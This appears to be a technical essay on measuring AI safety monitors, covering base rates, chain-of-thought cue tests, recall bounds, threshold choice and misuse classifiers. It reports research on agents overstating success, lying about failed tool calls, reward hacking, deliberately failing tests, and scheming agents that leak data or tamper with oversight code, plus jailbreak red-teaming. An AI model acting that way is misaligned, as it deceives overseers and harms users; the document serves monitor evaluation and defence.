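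The base rate in real use can be higher than 0.1%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of them. At that base rate, Gemini's precision would still be only about 5%.

The last column shows F1, a common summary score that combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

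F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart, so it falls with precision as misbehaviour becomes rarer. But when half the cases in a test set are misbehaviour, a poor monitor can have a respectable F1. A monitor that flags every case in such a set has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o-mini's overall rates with the true-or-false prompt give an F1 of 0.65, which is slightly worse.

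Unlike precision, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate, because recall is calculated only from cases of misbehaviour and the false positive rate only from innocent cases. Suppose a researcher adds innocent cases of the same kind until the test set has ten times as many. False positives and true negatives both grow about tenfold, so the false positive rate stays about the same. Recall does not change, but precision falls because there are about ten times as many false positives and no more true positives.

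A test set of this size in which half the cases are misbehaviour is also too small to measure the very low false positive rates needed when misbehaviour is rare. If a monitor flagged none of the 1,505 innocent cases, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. Innocent transcripts are usually easy to collect, so an evaluator could add many more.

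### When nearly every case is bad

The opposite imbalance can make a monitor look much better than it is. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* reported the earlier example of high precision alongside a false positive rate of 54% in a setting called Hinted MMLU, where a model earns reward on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers. The study also tested the same kind of monitor in a setting where the model earned reward by agreeing with the delusions of trusting users, and in another where it earned reward by not criticising its own answers to a word puzzle.

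In the table, a prompt counts as bad if it made the model cheat in at least 20% of the cases where cheating was possible. Recall is calculated from the study's published counts.

| Setting | Bad prompts | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 576 of 632 (91%) | 99% | 54% (30 of 56) | 95% |
| Agreeing with delusions | 39 of 86 (45%) | 87% | 4% (2 of 47) | 94% |
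| Word puzzle | 60 of 99 (61%) | 48% | 5% (2 of 39) | 94% |

Precision is almost identical in the three settings, although one monitor flagged more than half of the innocent prompts and another missed half of the bad ones. On Hinted MMLU, a monitor that flagged every prompt would have had a precision of 91%. The actual monitor's precision would have been about 65% if half of the prompts had been bad, and about 2% if 1% of them had been.

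Precision also depends on how the study separates bad prompts from innocent ones. When it counted a prompt as bad only if the model cheated at least 40% of the time, precision on Hinted MMLU fell to 85%, even though the monitor had flagged the same prompts.

### When the kinds of case change

Recall varies with the kind of misbehaviour, just as the false positive rates of the coding agents' permission checkers varied with the kind of innocent work. On AutoMonitor-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 has an overall recall of 83%, but it catches 99% of safety violations and only 67% of sycophancy. If nearly all the misbehaviour in a deployment were sycophancy, 83% would overestimate the monitor's recall there, whatever the base rate.

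Some misbehaviour will be of a kind no developer anticipated. It is difficult to test whether monitors can catch it, because commercial monitors have already been trained on most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted dataset, then testing them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excluded, including scheming, extreme sycophancy and deception about tool use.

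In the training data, for example, every call to an outside tool succeeded, and those conversations were labelled safe. In one test conversation, a call failed but the assistant told the user it had worked. The monitor had learned to treat tool calls as safe and did not flag the lie.

Across the seven test sets, the trained monitors caught an average of 39% of the misbehaviour. The researchers then added two detectors of unfamiliar input. One measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, and the other measures how far the model's internal activations are from those it produces on the training data. The combination raised recall to 45%, a larger gain than they got from using a monitor with 20 times as many parameters.

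Feng and colleagues measured recall at a threshold that flags only a small share, such as 1%, of familiar safe conversations. This threshold does not limit false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations, which an unfamiliarity detector will also flag. Axelsson had the same concern about intrusion tests in which the innocent traffic never changed. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili to check for such errors. They suggest adding unfamiliar harmless conversations to the training data as they appear, though an operator whose users often do new things could have many to add.

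Recall can fall even when the type of misbehaviour is familiar. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking and tested six models as monitors on 5,021 cases from six of those datasets. At a common threshold, false positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini classified 93% of all cases correctly. If about half of the cases contained reward hacking, its recall was about 89%, and its precision at a base rate of 1% would be about 29%. This is far better than the result for an older Gemini model on AutoMonitor-Bench, but the model, the prompt and the cases all differ, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

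Two of the six datasets contain long records of agents using tools over many steps. On these, recall for the four strongest monitors with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other four datasets. The long records make up less than a fifth of the cases, so the overall figures mostly describe shorter and easier ones. A company monitoring coding agents should expect recall closer to that on the long records. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in their labels, types of hacking and text format, so record length may not be the cause of the lower recall.

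They also fine-tuned a small model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Training improved the model's AUROC on five of the six but reduced it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. The format of the cases mattered even more. A model trained on free-form responses reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new cases in that format, but only 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, slightly worse than guessing.

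## Chain-of-thought monitors when single cases cannot be labelled

Feng and colleagues could score their monitors because they knew which test conversations contained misbehaviour, but in some experiments researchers cannot know this. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. A common test of such a monitor is to plant a cue in a question and see whether the monitor can tell that the cue caused the answer. But the model might have given the same answer without the cue, so researchers cannot label any single answer as caused by it, and they do not know how many cases the monitor missed.

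Developers rely on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, some of which plant cues. Others check whether the reasoning shows the steps needed for a correct solution, or whether it reveals a property of the outcome, such as reward hacking. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Judging whether such a change is real depends partly on how well the tests measure recall.

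### An experiment with planted cues

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models. In one group of tasks, a model makes an everyday choice, such as which of two flights to book. The researchers recorded its usual choice, then added a detail that counted against it, such as a passing remark that critics object to one airline's labour practices. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the choice. The researchers told the monitor which detail to look for but not what the model had chosen without it.

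The researchers presented each detail in two ways. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. The monitor caught between 60% and 94% of the changed answers, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. In the implicit version, the detail was only an aside or a pattern in the examples. The detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four groups of tasks, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth. A monitor's recall on models told to deceive may therefore greatly overstate its recall on models influenced implicitly.

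On the everyday choices, the monitor caught 16% of the changes in the implicit version, but only 5% when a well-meant system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) discouraged the models from paying attention to irrelevant details. The details still changed the models' choices, but the models mentioned them less in their reasoning. The monitor did much better when the models had to piece the damaging fact together from several scattered statements, and so had to work through it in writing, though it still missed about half of the changes.

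These detection rates are calculated as if the planted detail caused every changed answer. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so some answers could have changed without it. Duzan and Stickland reduced this problem by first checking that each model's usual answer was stable. The problem is harder to avoid when the usual answer varies more.

### Bounds on the true recall

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much such an experiment can establish. Suppose the cue favours one answer to a question, the "target answer", and the researchers run the model many times with the cue and many times without it.

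| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p*₁ | Share of runs with the cue that give the target answer | 60% |
| *p*₀ | Share of runs without the cue that give the target answer | 20% |
| *t*, observed recall | Share of target answers in the cued runs that the monitor flags | 50% |
| *c*, recall on cue-caused answers | Share flagged among target answers that the model would not have given without the cue | Unknown |

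In 100 runs with the cue, the model gives the target answer 60 times, and the monitor flags 30 of those. Without the cue, the model would give that answer about 20 times. So at least 40 of the 60 answers are due to the cue, but the researchers cannot tell which ones.

If all 30 flags fall on those 40 answers, the monitor's recall on them is 30/40, or 75%. At the other extreme, 20 flags fall on the answers the model would have given anyway and only 10 fall on the cue-caused answers, so recall is 10/40, or 25%. The experiment is compatible with any recall between 25% and 75%.

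The general formulas follow the same reasoning. Let *q* be the smallest possible share of target answers that are due to the cue:

*q* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

upper bound on *c* = *t* / *q*, or 1 if that is smaller

lower bound on *c* = (*t* + *q* − 1) / *q*, or 0 if that is larger

The cue could have caused more than 40 of the answers, because it can also steer a model away from the target answer in some runs. If it did so in 10 runs, 50 of the 60 answers would be due to the cue, and recall on them would be between 40% and 60%. This range falls inside the original one, so the original bounds still hold.

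More runs would make the estimates of *p*₁, *p*₀ and *t* more precise, but would not close the gap between the bounds. The gap depends mainly on how often the model gives the target answer without the cue. The table keeps *p*₁ at 60% and observed recall at 50%.

| Target answers without the cue | Possible recall on cue-caused answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 45% to 55% |
| 10% | 40% to 60% |
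| 20% | 25% to 75% |
| 30% | 0% to 100% |

In the first row, every target answer is due to the cue, so the observed recall is the true recall. In the last row, the experiment provides no information about the monitor's recall on answers due to the cue. A good test therefore uses a target answer that the model would almost never give without the cue.

Pairing each cued run with an uncued one does not solve the problem. Fu and colleagues point out that starting both from the same random seed does not show that the uncued run replays the cued one with only the cue removed.

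The bounds also count an answer as cue-caused only if the model would not have reached it without the hint. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a model uses a correct hint in 80% of runs, but the hint changes the outcome in only 60%. In the 20% of runs where the model uses the hint but would have reached the same answer anyway, a monitor that reports use of the hint is right in the everyday sense, even though these answers do not count as cue-caused.

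A wide range of possible recall values can still support a firm conclusion. In Duzan and Stickland's tests on everyday choices, the monitor caught 16% of the changed answers. Even if the planted details caused only half of those changes, its recall on that half would be at most 32%.

### When the two bounds disagree

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's evaluations, introduced a measure of recall that Fu and colleagues show is the upper bound. The measure assumes that as many flags as possible fall on cue-caused answers, so it can far exceed the true recall when a cue has little effect. If a cue raises the rate of the target answer from 30% to 31%, a monitor needs to flag only one target answer in 31 to reach an upper bound of 100%, while the lower bound is zero. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026),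 which accompanied OpenAI's release of some of the tests and code, added a filter to make the results less sensitive to questions on which noise is much larger than the cue's effect. In October 2026, OpenAI researchers published bounds equivalent to those of Fu and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They trained each of three models in three ways to describe how a cue affected its answers, and tested each trained version with three monitors, giving 27 comparisons. To account for false alarms, they multiplied each bound by the monitor's true negative rate (1 minus its false positive rate), which gave an upper and a lower score. Averaged over the tasks, the upper score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower score in 26.

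Results on individual tasks were less consistent. In one task, Qwen3.5-4B answered logic questions that came with a suggested answer, and GPT-OSS-120B monitored its reasoning. After one kind of training, the upper score rose from 52.25 to 64.70, but the lower score fell from 37.84 to 31.62. The true value could have risen from 38 to 65 or fallen from 52 to 32, so reporting only the upper score would have implied an improvement that the data do not establish. With Qwen3-32B monitoring the same answers, the upper score fell by 5.84 points and the lower score rose by 5.04.

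The evidence of improvement is much stronger when the new lower score exceeds the old upper score. With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, reinforcement learning raised the range for Mistral Small 3.2 from 37 to 46 before training to 62 to 76 afterwards, so the true value must have risen unless sampling error explains the gap. About half of the 27 comparisons pass this stricter test. A higher score could still come from fewer false alarms instead of better recall.

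Sampling error matters because each evaluation ran each question only eight times with the cue and eight times without it. If a model's true rate of giving the target answer without the cue is 20%, there is a 17% chance that none of the eight runs without the cue gives it. The calculated bounds would then coincide, making the result look more certain than it is.

### A score that multiplies recall by the true negative rate

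The score that Fu and colleagues used is a variant of one from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In its simplest form:

score = recall × true negative rate

Like the two rates it combines, the score does not depend on the base rate, which makes it more suitable than F1 for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. *CoT monitorability* (2026) imagines five models whose monitor has a recall and a true negative rate of 99% on each. The score is 0.98 for all five. F1 would be 0.99 for a model that misbehaves in 90% of runs but 0.66 for one that misbehaves in 1%, so the safest model would appear the hardest to monitor. (The post gives 0.33 for the latter, but its own formula gives 0.66.)

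A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero. One that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

However, a single number cannot show which kind of error a monitor makes. The three monitors below have the same score. The last three columns apply each monitor's rates to 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour.

| Recall | True negative rate | Score | Misses | False flags | Precision |
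|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | 0.64 | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 20 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 100% | 64% | 0.64 | 0 | 3,564 | 3% |

The first monitor would suit an operator with few reviewers, and the third might suit one for whom a single miss would be disastrous. If a developer's monitor scored 0.64 two years in a row, it could have changed from resembling the first monitor to resembling the third without anyone noticing.

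The score also barely reflects the improvements that matter most when misbehaviour is rare. In the earlier table for a monitor with 90% recall, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raised precision from 8% to 47% at a base rate of 0.1%. The same change raises the score only from 0.891 to 0.899.

In planted-cue experiments, the true negative rate also misses some possible false positives. Fu and colleagues measured it on cued runs in which the model did *not* give the target answer, so it does not count flags on target answers that the model would have given without the cue. In the example with 60 target answers, up to 20 of the 30 flags could be of this kind.

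### When the reference labels are wrong

In the planted-cue experiments, researchers know that they lack labels for single cases. A test set can also have labels that look reliable but are wrong. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* when testing a panel of three language models for false alarms. The panel read the full records of 40 runs that the researchers had selected as honest and flagged two, an apparent false positive rate of 5%.

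Both flags were correct. In one run the agent was asked to speed up a search program, and in the other to propose a research idea. Separate reviews of the full records labelled both runs as reward hacks, one unanimously and the other by two votes to one. The reference audit, which reruns an agent's work on new data and checks for inflated scores or altered files, had missed both. The panel flagged none of the other 38 runs.

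Language models also supplied the corrected labels, so those labels may share some of the panel's mistakes. The sample of 38 runs is too small to show that false alarms are rare, since the 95% confidence interval for their rate extends to 9.1%. Still, two wrong labels accounted for the panel's entire apparent false positive rate.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of supposedly innocent cases that are really bad. With *r* for recall and *f* for the true false positive rate, as before:

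measured false positive rate = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A perfect monitor catches all misbehaviour (*r* = 1) and flags no innocent transcripts (*f* = 0), so its measured false positive rate is *e*, the share of "innocent" transcripts that are mislabelled. If 20 of 10,000 "innocent" transcripts actually contain misbehaviour, that rate is 0.2%. Mislabelled cases set a minimum for the measured rate, and the minimum is higher for monitors that catch more misbehaviour.

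| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| True false positive rate | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Flags on the 20 mislabelled transcripts | 18 | 10 |
| Flags on the 9,980 innocent transcripts | about 1 | about 5 |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.19% | 0.15% |

Monitor A is better on both counts, but its measured false positive rate is worse. Twenty wrong labels in 10,000 would hardly matter at false positive rates of 10% or more, but they can outnumber the real false alarms at the very low rates needed when misbehaviour is rare.

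A similar problem arises when an evaluator assumes that a sample of ordinary transcripts is free of misbehaviour. The share of wrong labels then equals the base rate of misbehaviour. If the evaluator uses the resulting false positive rate to calculate precision, even a perfect monitor appears to have a precision of only about 50%, because the calculation counts each true flag again as a false one.

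Rechecking the flagged cases removes most of these errors and takes little work if there are few flags. But an evaluator who rechecks only flagged cases can lower the measured false positive rate and will never find misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Reviewers who know that a case was flagged may also defer to the flag. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases, without telling the reviewers which are which, is fairer.

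### Labelling intent or labelling actions

Rechecking helps only if a careful reviewer could determine the right label. For "intentional misalignment", where a model knowingly acts against its developer's rules, a reviewer may not be able to tell from the transcript, as with the biased loan summaries. Suppose an agent writes a backup script that copies a folder of passwords to a public server. If the agent's reasoning mentions collecting the passwords later, the intent is clear. Without that mention, the script could be a careless mistake.

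This ambiguity is a particular problem for adversarial testing, in which a "red team" tries to produce misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The obvious way to fool a monitor that looks for bad intent is to remove the evidence of intent. But an expert could not label the resulting transcripts with confidence either, so they are poor evidence that the monitor failed. More of the red team's examples become ambiguous in this way as it tries harder to fool the monitor.

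Ambiguous cases also limit what an operator can learn from flags in real use. Suppose reviewers check 20 flags and find five clear cases of bad intent, five clear mistakes by the monitor and ten they cannot decide. Precision could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and reading more transcripts of the same kind would not narrow the range.

One reply is to label actions and outcomes instead. In a test environment, an evaluator can check whether the passwords reached the public server, whatever the agent was thinking. A red team can then search for clear misses, where the passwords leaked and the monitor raised no flag. This approach suits monitors such as Claude Code's, which block dangerous actions regardless of motive.

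Outcome checks can miss cheating, as the audit that missed two reward hacks did. They can also label honest work as cheating. A test's designers might set a length limit that they believe no honest program can meet, and count every pass as cheating. If a model finds an honest program within the limit, the test will label it as cheating, and a monitor that correctly does not flag it will appear to have missed a case.

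Outcome labels also don't always show whether an agent misbehaved deliberately. Developers may need to know this, because a careless agent may need better instructions, while one that deliberately leaks passwords may have to be withdrawn. And some misbehaviour has no distinctive outcome in any single run. A model that deliberately fails a test gives the same wrong answer as one that doesn't know the right answer. Researchers can compare how often a model fails with and without a reason to fail, but like the planted-cue experiment, this can show that some of the failures are deliberate without showing which ones.

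## Monitors for scheming and the choice of threshold

Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend, is hard to label because it depends on intent. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving agents secret goals and checking which agents achieved them. Their monitors are prompted language models that read an agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. The researchers removed the agent's reasoning from this input because it may be unreliable and future models may not write any.

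### Training on invented transcripts

Current models rarely scheme unprompted, so the researchers generated 2,000 synthetic transcripts to develop the monitors, half with scheming and half without. One pipeline, STRIDE, had a language model write a whole transcript at once and revise it until a second model rated it realistic. The other, Gloom, had one model act as the agent while another invented the tool outputs. In one Gloom transcript, the agent speeds up a financial company's database but also adds a job, which it describes as performance monitoring, that sends customers' social security numbers to an outside server every 15 minutes.

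Storf and colleagues used a model to check the synthetic transcripts, and told it what the agent was supposed to do so that it only had to confirm that the agent had done it. Without this information, a checker that missed the same cases as the monitor would have discarded the ones the monitor needed to learn from.

The test set contained 7,500 transcripts from ControlArena, a collection of environments where agents run real code. Every agent had an ordinary task, such as adding cloud storage, and half also had a secret one, such as creating a hidden administrator account. Automated checks determined whether the secret task had succeeded. The researchers excluded the 49% of secret-task runs where it failed or was never attempted, because they could not tell these two cases apart. The measured recall therefore covers only successful scheming, though an operator would also want to catch failed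 attempts.

Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues judged monitors by partial AUROC, here the average recall over false positive rates from 0% to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. When they used the synthetic data to choose the best pairing of one of 15 prompts with one of three models, the test scores were 0.87 with STRIDE and 0.85 with Gloom.

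The researchers then tried to beat the best of the 15 prompts by rewriting prompts by hand, by automated prompt optimisation and, for one open model, by fine-tuning. Only rewriting by hand on STRIDE clearly succeeded. An instruction that corrected one kind of mistake often caused another, because it shifted the monitor's suspicion scores for all transcripts. A monitor developed on 1,000 separate ControlArena transcripts scored only 0.81, so the artificial training data were probably not the main limitation.

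Scores also varied widely between environments. With its best prompt, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 0.99 on command-line tasks but 0.75 on tasks where the agent could tamper with the code used to oversee it. Monitors often missed cases where the agent disclosed a suspicious action but presented it as harmless.

Like Axelsson, Storf and colleagues focused on low false positive rates because they expect their target to be rare. But their score averages over false positive rates up to 20%, which is far too high for a rare target. Rates below 0.1% make up only 0.5% of that range, so a monitor could catch nothing at those rates and lose at most 0.005 points.

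### Three rules for choosing a threshold

Even a good monitor needs a threshold. The classic approach, from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to fix the highest acceptable false positive rate and then maximise recall. They proved that the best test flags the items with the highest likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is for a bad item than for an innocent one. If a monitor's likelihood ratio rises with its score, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the false positive rate within the limit.

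An operator has to estimate that threshold from a sample of innocent cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum sample size. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent innocent cases. To be confident, except with probability *δ*, that the false positive rate is at most *α*, the operator needs:

*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

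Limiting false alarms to 5% of innocent cases with 95% confidence requires a sample of 59 innocent cases, and limiting them to 0.1% requires 2,995. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent innocent cases, too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold. The limit also holds only if new cases resemble the sample. In another experiment, thresholds intended to give false alarms on at most 10% of innocent cases gave them on 19% to 20%.

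A different approach is to compare the costs of the two errors, much like the break-even rule for acting on flags. Let *p* be the probability that a transcript is bad, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the transcript has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, while leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when:

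*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule for calibrated scores, which can be read as probabilities.

The rule applies to each transcript separately, so a monitor's overall precision can mislead. In the earlier worked example, 2% of all flags at the low threshold were correct, but only about 0.2% of the extra flags, those not raised at the middle threshold, were correct. If flags are worth acting on only when at least 1% are correct, the low threshold meets that standard overall, but the extra flags aren't worth acting on.

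Suspicion scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so an operator has to convert them first, using the base rate in actual use.

The simplest rule for choosing a threshold is to flag as many transcripts as reviewers can read. If a team can review 100 of a million transcripts a day, the monitor's false positive rate can be at most about 0.01%, even when every flagged transcript is a false positive. The team could rank the day's transcripts by score and read the top 100. This is awkward with a ten-point scale, because far more than 100 transcripts may share the highest score.

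### When the rules disagree

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed for both innocent and bad transcripts, with equal spread and means three standard deviations apart. The monitor scores a million transcripts a day, of which 100 are bad. The table shows what each rule would do.

| Rule | Recall | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 46% | 1,000 | 4% |
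| A miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm | 21% | 72 | 23% |
| A miss costs 1,000 times as much | 77% | 11,700 | 0.7% |
| A miss costs 100,000 times as much | 99% | 232,000 | 0.04% |
| 100 reviews a day | 22% | 78 | 22% |

The reviewers' capacity suits an operator for whom a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, 100 reviews are far too few, because the next transcript in the queue would have about a 9% chance of containing misbehaviour and reading it would be worth roughly 85 times its cost. The operator should then hire more reviewers or add a cheaper automated check.

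The rules also give different results if misbehaviour becomes ten times as common. With a fixed false positive rate, recall stays at 46%. The rule that weights a miss 1,000 times as heavily as a false alarm lowers the threshold, which raises recall from 77% to 93%. With a fixed quota of 100 reviews a day, recall falls from 22% to 9%, because there are now 1,000 bad transcripts and the number of reviews has not changed.

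### Catastrophic misses and too many alarms

The argument for favouring recall is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm may waste a few minutes, whereas a scheming agent that the monitor misses might disable its own oversight or leak data that nobody can get back. Storf and colleagues also warn that misses can create unwarranted confidence in an unsafe system.

But an operator who literally treats a miss as vastly worse than a false flag will flag almost everything. In the table, catching 99% of bad transcripts means 232,000 false flags a day. No team could read them all, and unread flags don't prevent any harm. Nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe precisely either, and a tenfold error in the estimate would move the threshold a long way.

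Low recall also matters less when a model misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor catches 24% of bad transcripts and its misses are independent, it has a 94% chance of flagging at least one of ten such transcripts. That may be enough for a developer to discover the tendency and investigate. But a scheming model might find a method that the monitor misses every time, and some actions do their damage the first time.

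The threshold should probably depend on what the agent is about to do. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, the operator can accept many false alarms if each one only makes the agent pause and ask for confirmation. For ordinary transcripts that people review later, keeping false alarms low matters more, because each one takes review time that could go to a more suspicious transcript.

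### What AUROC hides

The monitor with two normal distributions has a high AUROC, about 0.98, but its recall at low false positive rates is much less impressive.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision if 0.1% of transcripts are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 70% |

This monitor would also score about 0.92 on Storf and colleagues' partial AUROC, better than the monitors they selected.

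A monitor can be far more useful than another with a higher AUROC. For example, a monitor that scores 90% of bad transcripts above every innocent one, but cannot distinguish the other 10% from innocent transcripts, has an AUROC of only 0.95. It can still catch 90% of bad transcripts with no false alarms.

Gao found similar gaps in real monitors. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Another monitor used an agent's activations just after it had seen a planted malicious instruction to predict whether the agent would obey. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Part of that gap arises because Gao calculated AUROC over single attempts but false alarms over groups of ten attempts at the same task, where false alarms add up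 as they did in Raghav's runs.

One proposed remedy, taken from research on privacy attacks, is to report recall at fixed false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the lowest false positive rates are easy to see. In that research, an attack that reliably exposes one person in 1,000 is serious even if it does no better than chance on everyone else, but an average over all thresholds hides it.

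The main objection is that these figures are noisy. Storf and colleagues had 3,750 innocent test transcripts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about four false alarms, and a few odd transcripts could change the recall substantially. They considered a version of AUROC with a logarithmic scale but found it unstable and sensitive to the lowest false positive rate it included, so they compromised on partial AUROC. Flores and colleagues object that partial areas do not clearly correspond to any decision an operator faces. They prefer to average the harm from errors over a plausible range of assumptions about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. This average has a clearer meaning, but it requires scores that work as probabilities.

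The area under the precision-recall curve is another measure often suggested for rare targets. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the widespread belief that it is generally better than the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. Like precision, it also changes with the test set's base rate.

AUROC is still reasonable for comparing monitors when nobody knows how many cases reviewers will be able to read, which is the purpose Flores and colleagues give for it. An operator who knows the approximate limit should look at recall near that limit. Because that estimate is noisy, it is better to collect more innocent transcripts and publish confidence intervals than to rely on AUROC, which is more precise but averages over thresholds the operator would not use.

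### Two classifiers for misuse

Two systems published in January 2026 show how developers set thresholds for real products. Both target people who misuse a model, so a false negative is a harmful request or answer that the system misses, whether or not the model misbehaved.

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* distinguishes ordinary benign requests from "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a student might ask how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, or a programmer might ask for code to be checked for security holes.

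DeepMind chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss counts for more than a single false alarm on an ordinary request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much, even though the false positive rate on ordinary requests has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

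The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing so many attacks. The table shows how this affected the design they selected.

| Error rate | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary very long requests flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Hard-negative conversations flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
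| Short attacks missed | 17% | 9% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 39% | 26% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 70% | 42% |

With the higher weight, the probe flagged hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary short requests. The underlying rates are rough, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 149 short requests and 61 conversations. Hard negatives add little to the overall false positive rate if few people send them, but a security professional might send many.

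A threshold can also fail when requests become longer. One probe design flagged 1.1% of ordinary short requests but 82% of very long ones, most of them over 900,000 tokens (word fragments). The probe used the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the request, so a longer request gave it more chances of a false alarm.

Anthropic's system targets jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks on inputs and outputs with classifiers that assess both together. This helps detect coded answers that may look harmless without the question, such as one that calls chemicals "food flavorings".

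In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This resembles Neyman and Pearson's rule, except that some of the flagged conversations may be harmful. They then ran the final system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Nobody labelled that traffic, so the figure combines true and false flags, and the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

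Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% for the original system, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* had reported that the increase on live traffic was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which flagged 0.073% of live traffic. The new system flagged about a third less than that.

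The evidence on misses comes from people paid to break the system. They made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, a jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design. The rate per attempt fell by almost three-quarters, but the difference could be due to chance because there was only one success against the newer design. Neither rate measures how often the classifier misses harmful answers, because most attempts would not have produced them even without the classifier.

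DeepMind's 0.7% and Anthropic's 0.05% do not show which system is better, because DeepMind tested on coding requests, which are much closer to cyberattacks than most conversations are to weapons research. Anthropic's live test gives a better estimate of how often users will be refused, but the single figure does not show which users are refused. In a separate comparison at the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, Anthropic's probe resisted jailbreaks almost as well as a fine-tuned language model but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

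## Claude Code's auto mode, a two-stage classifier in daily use

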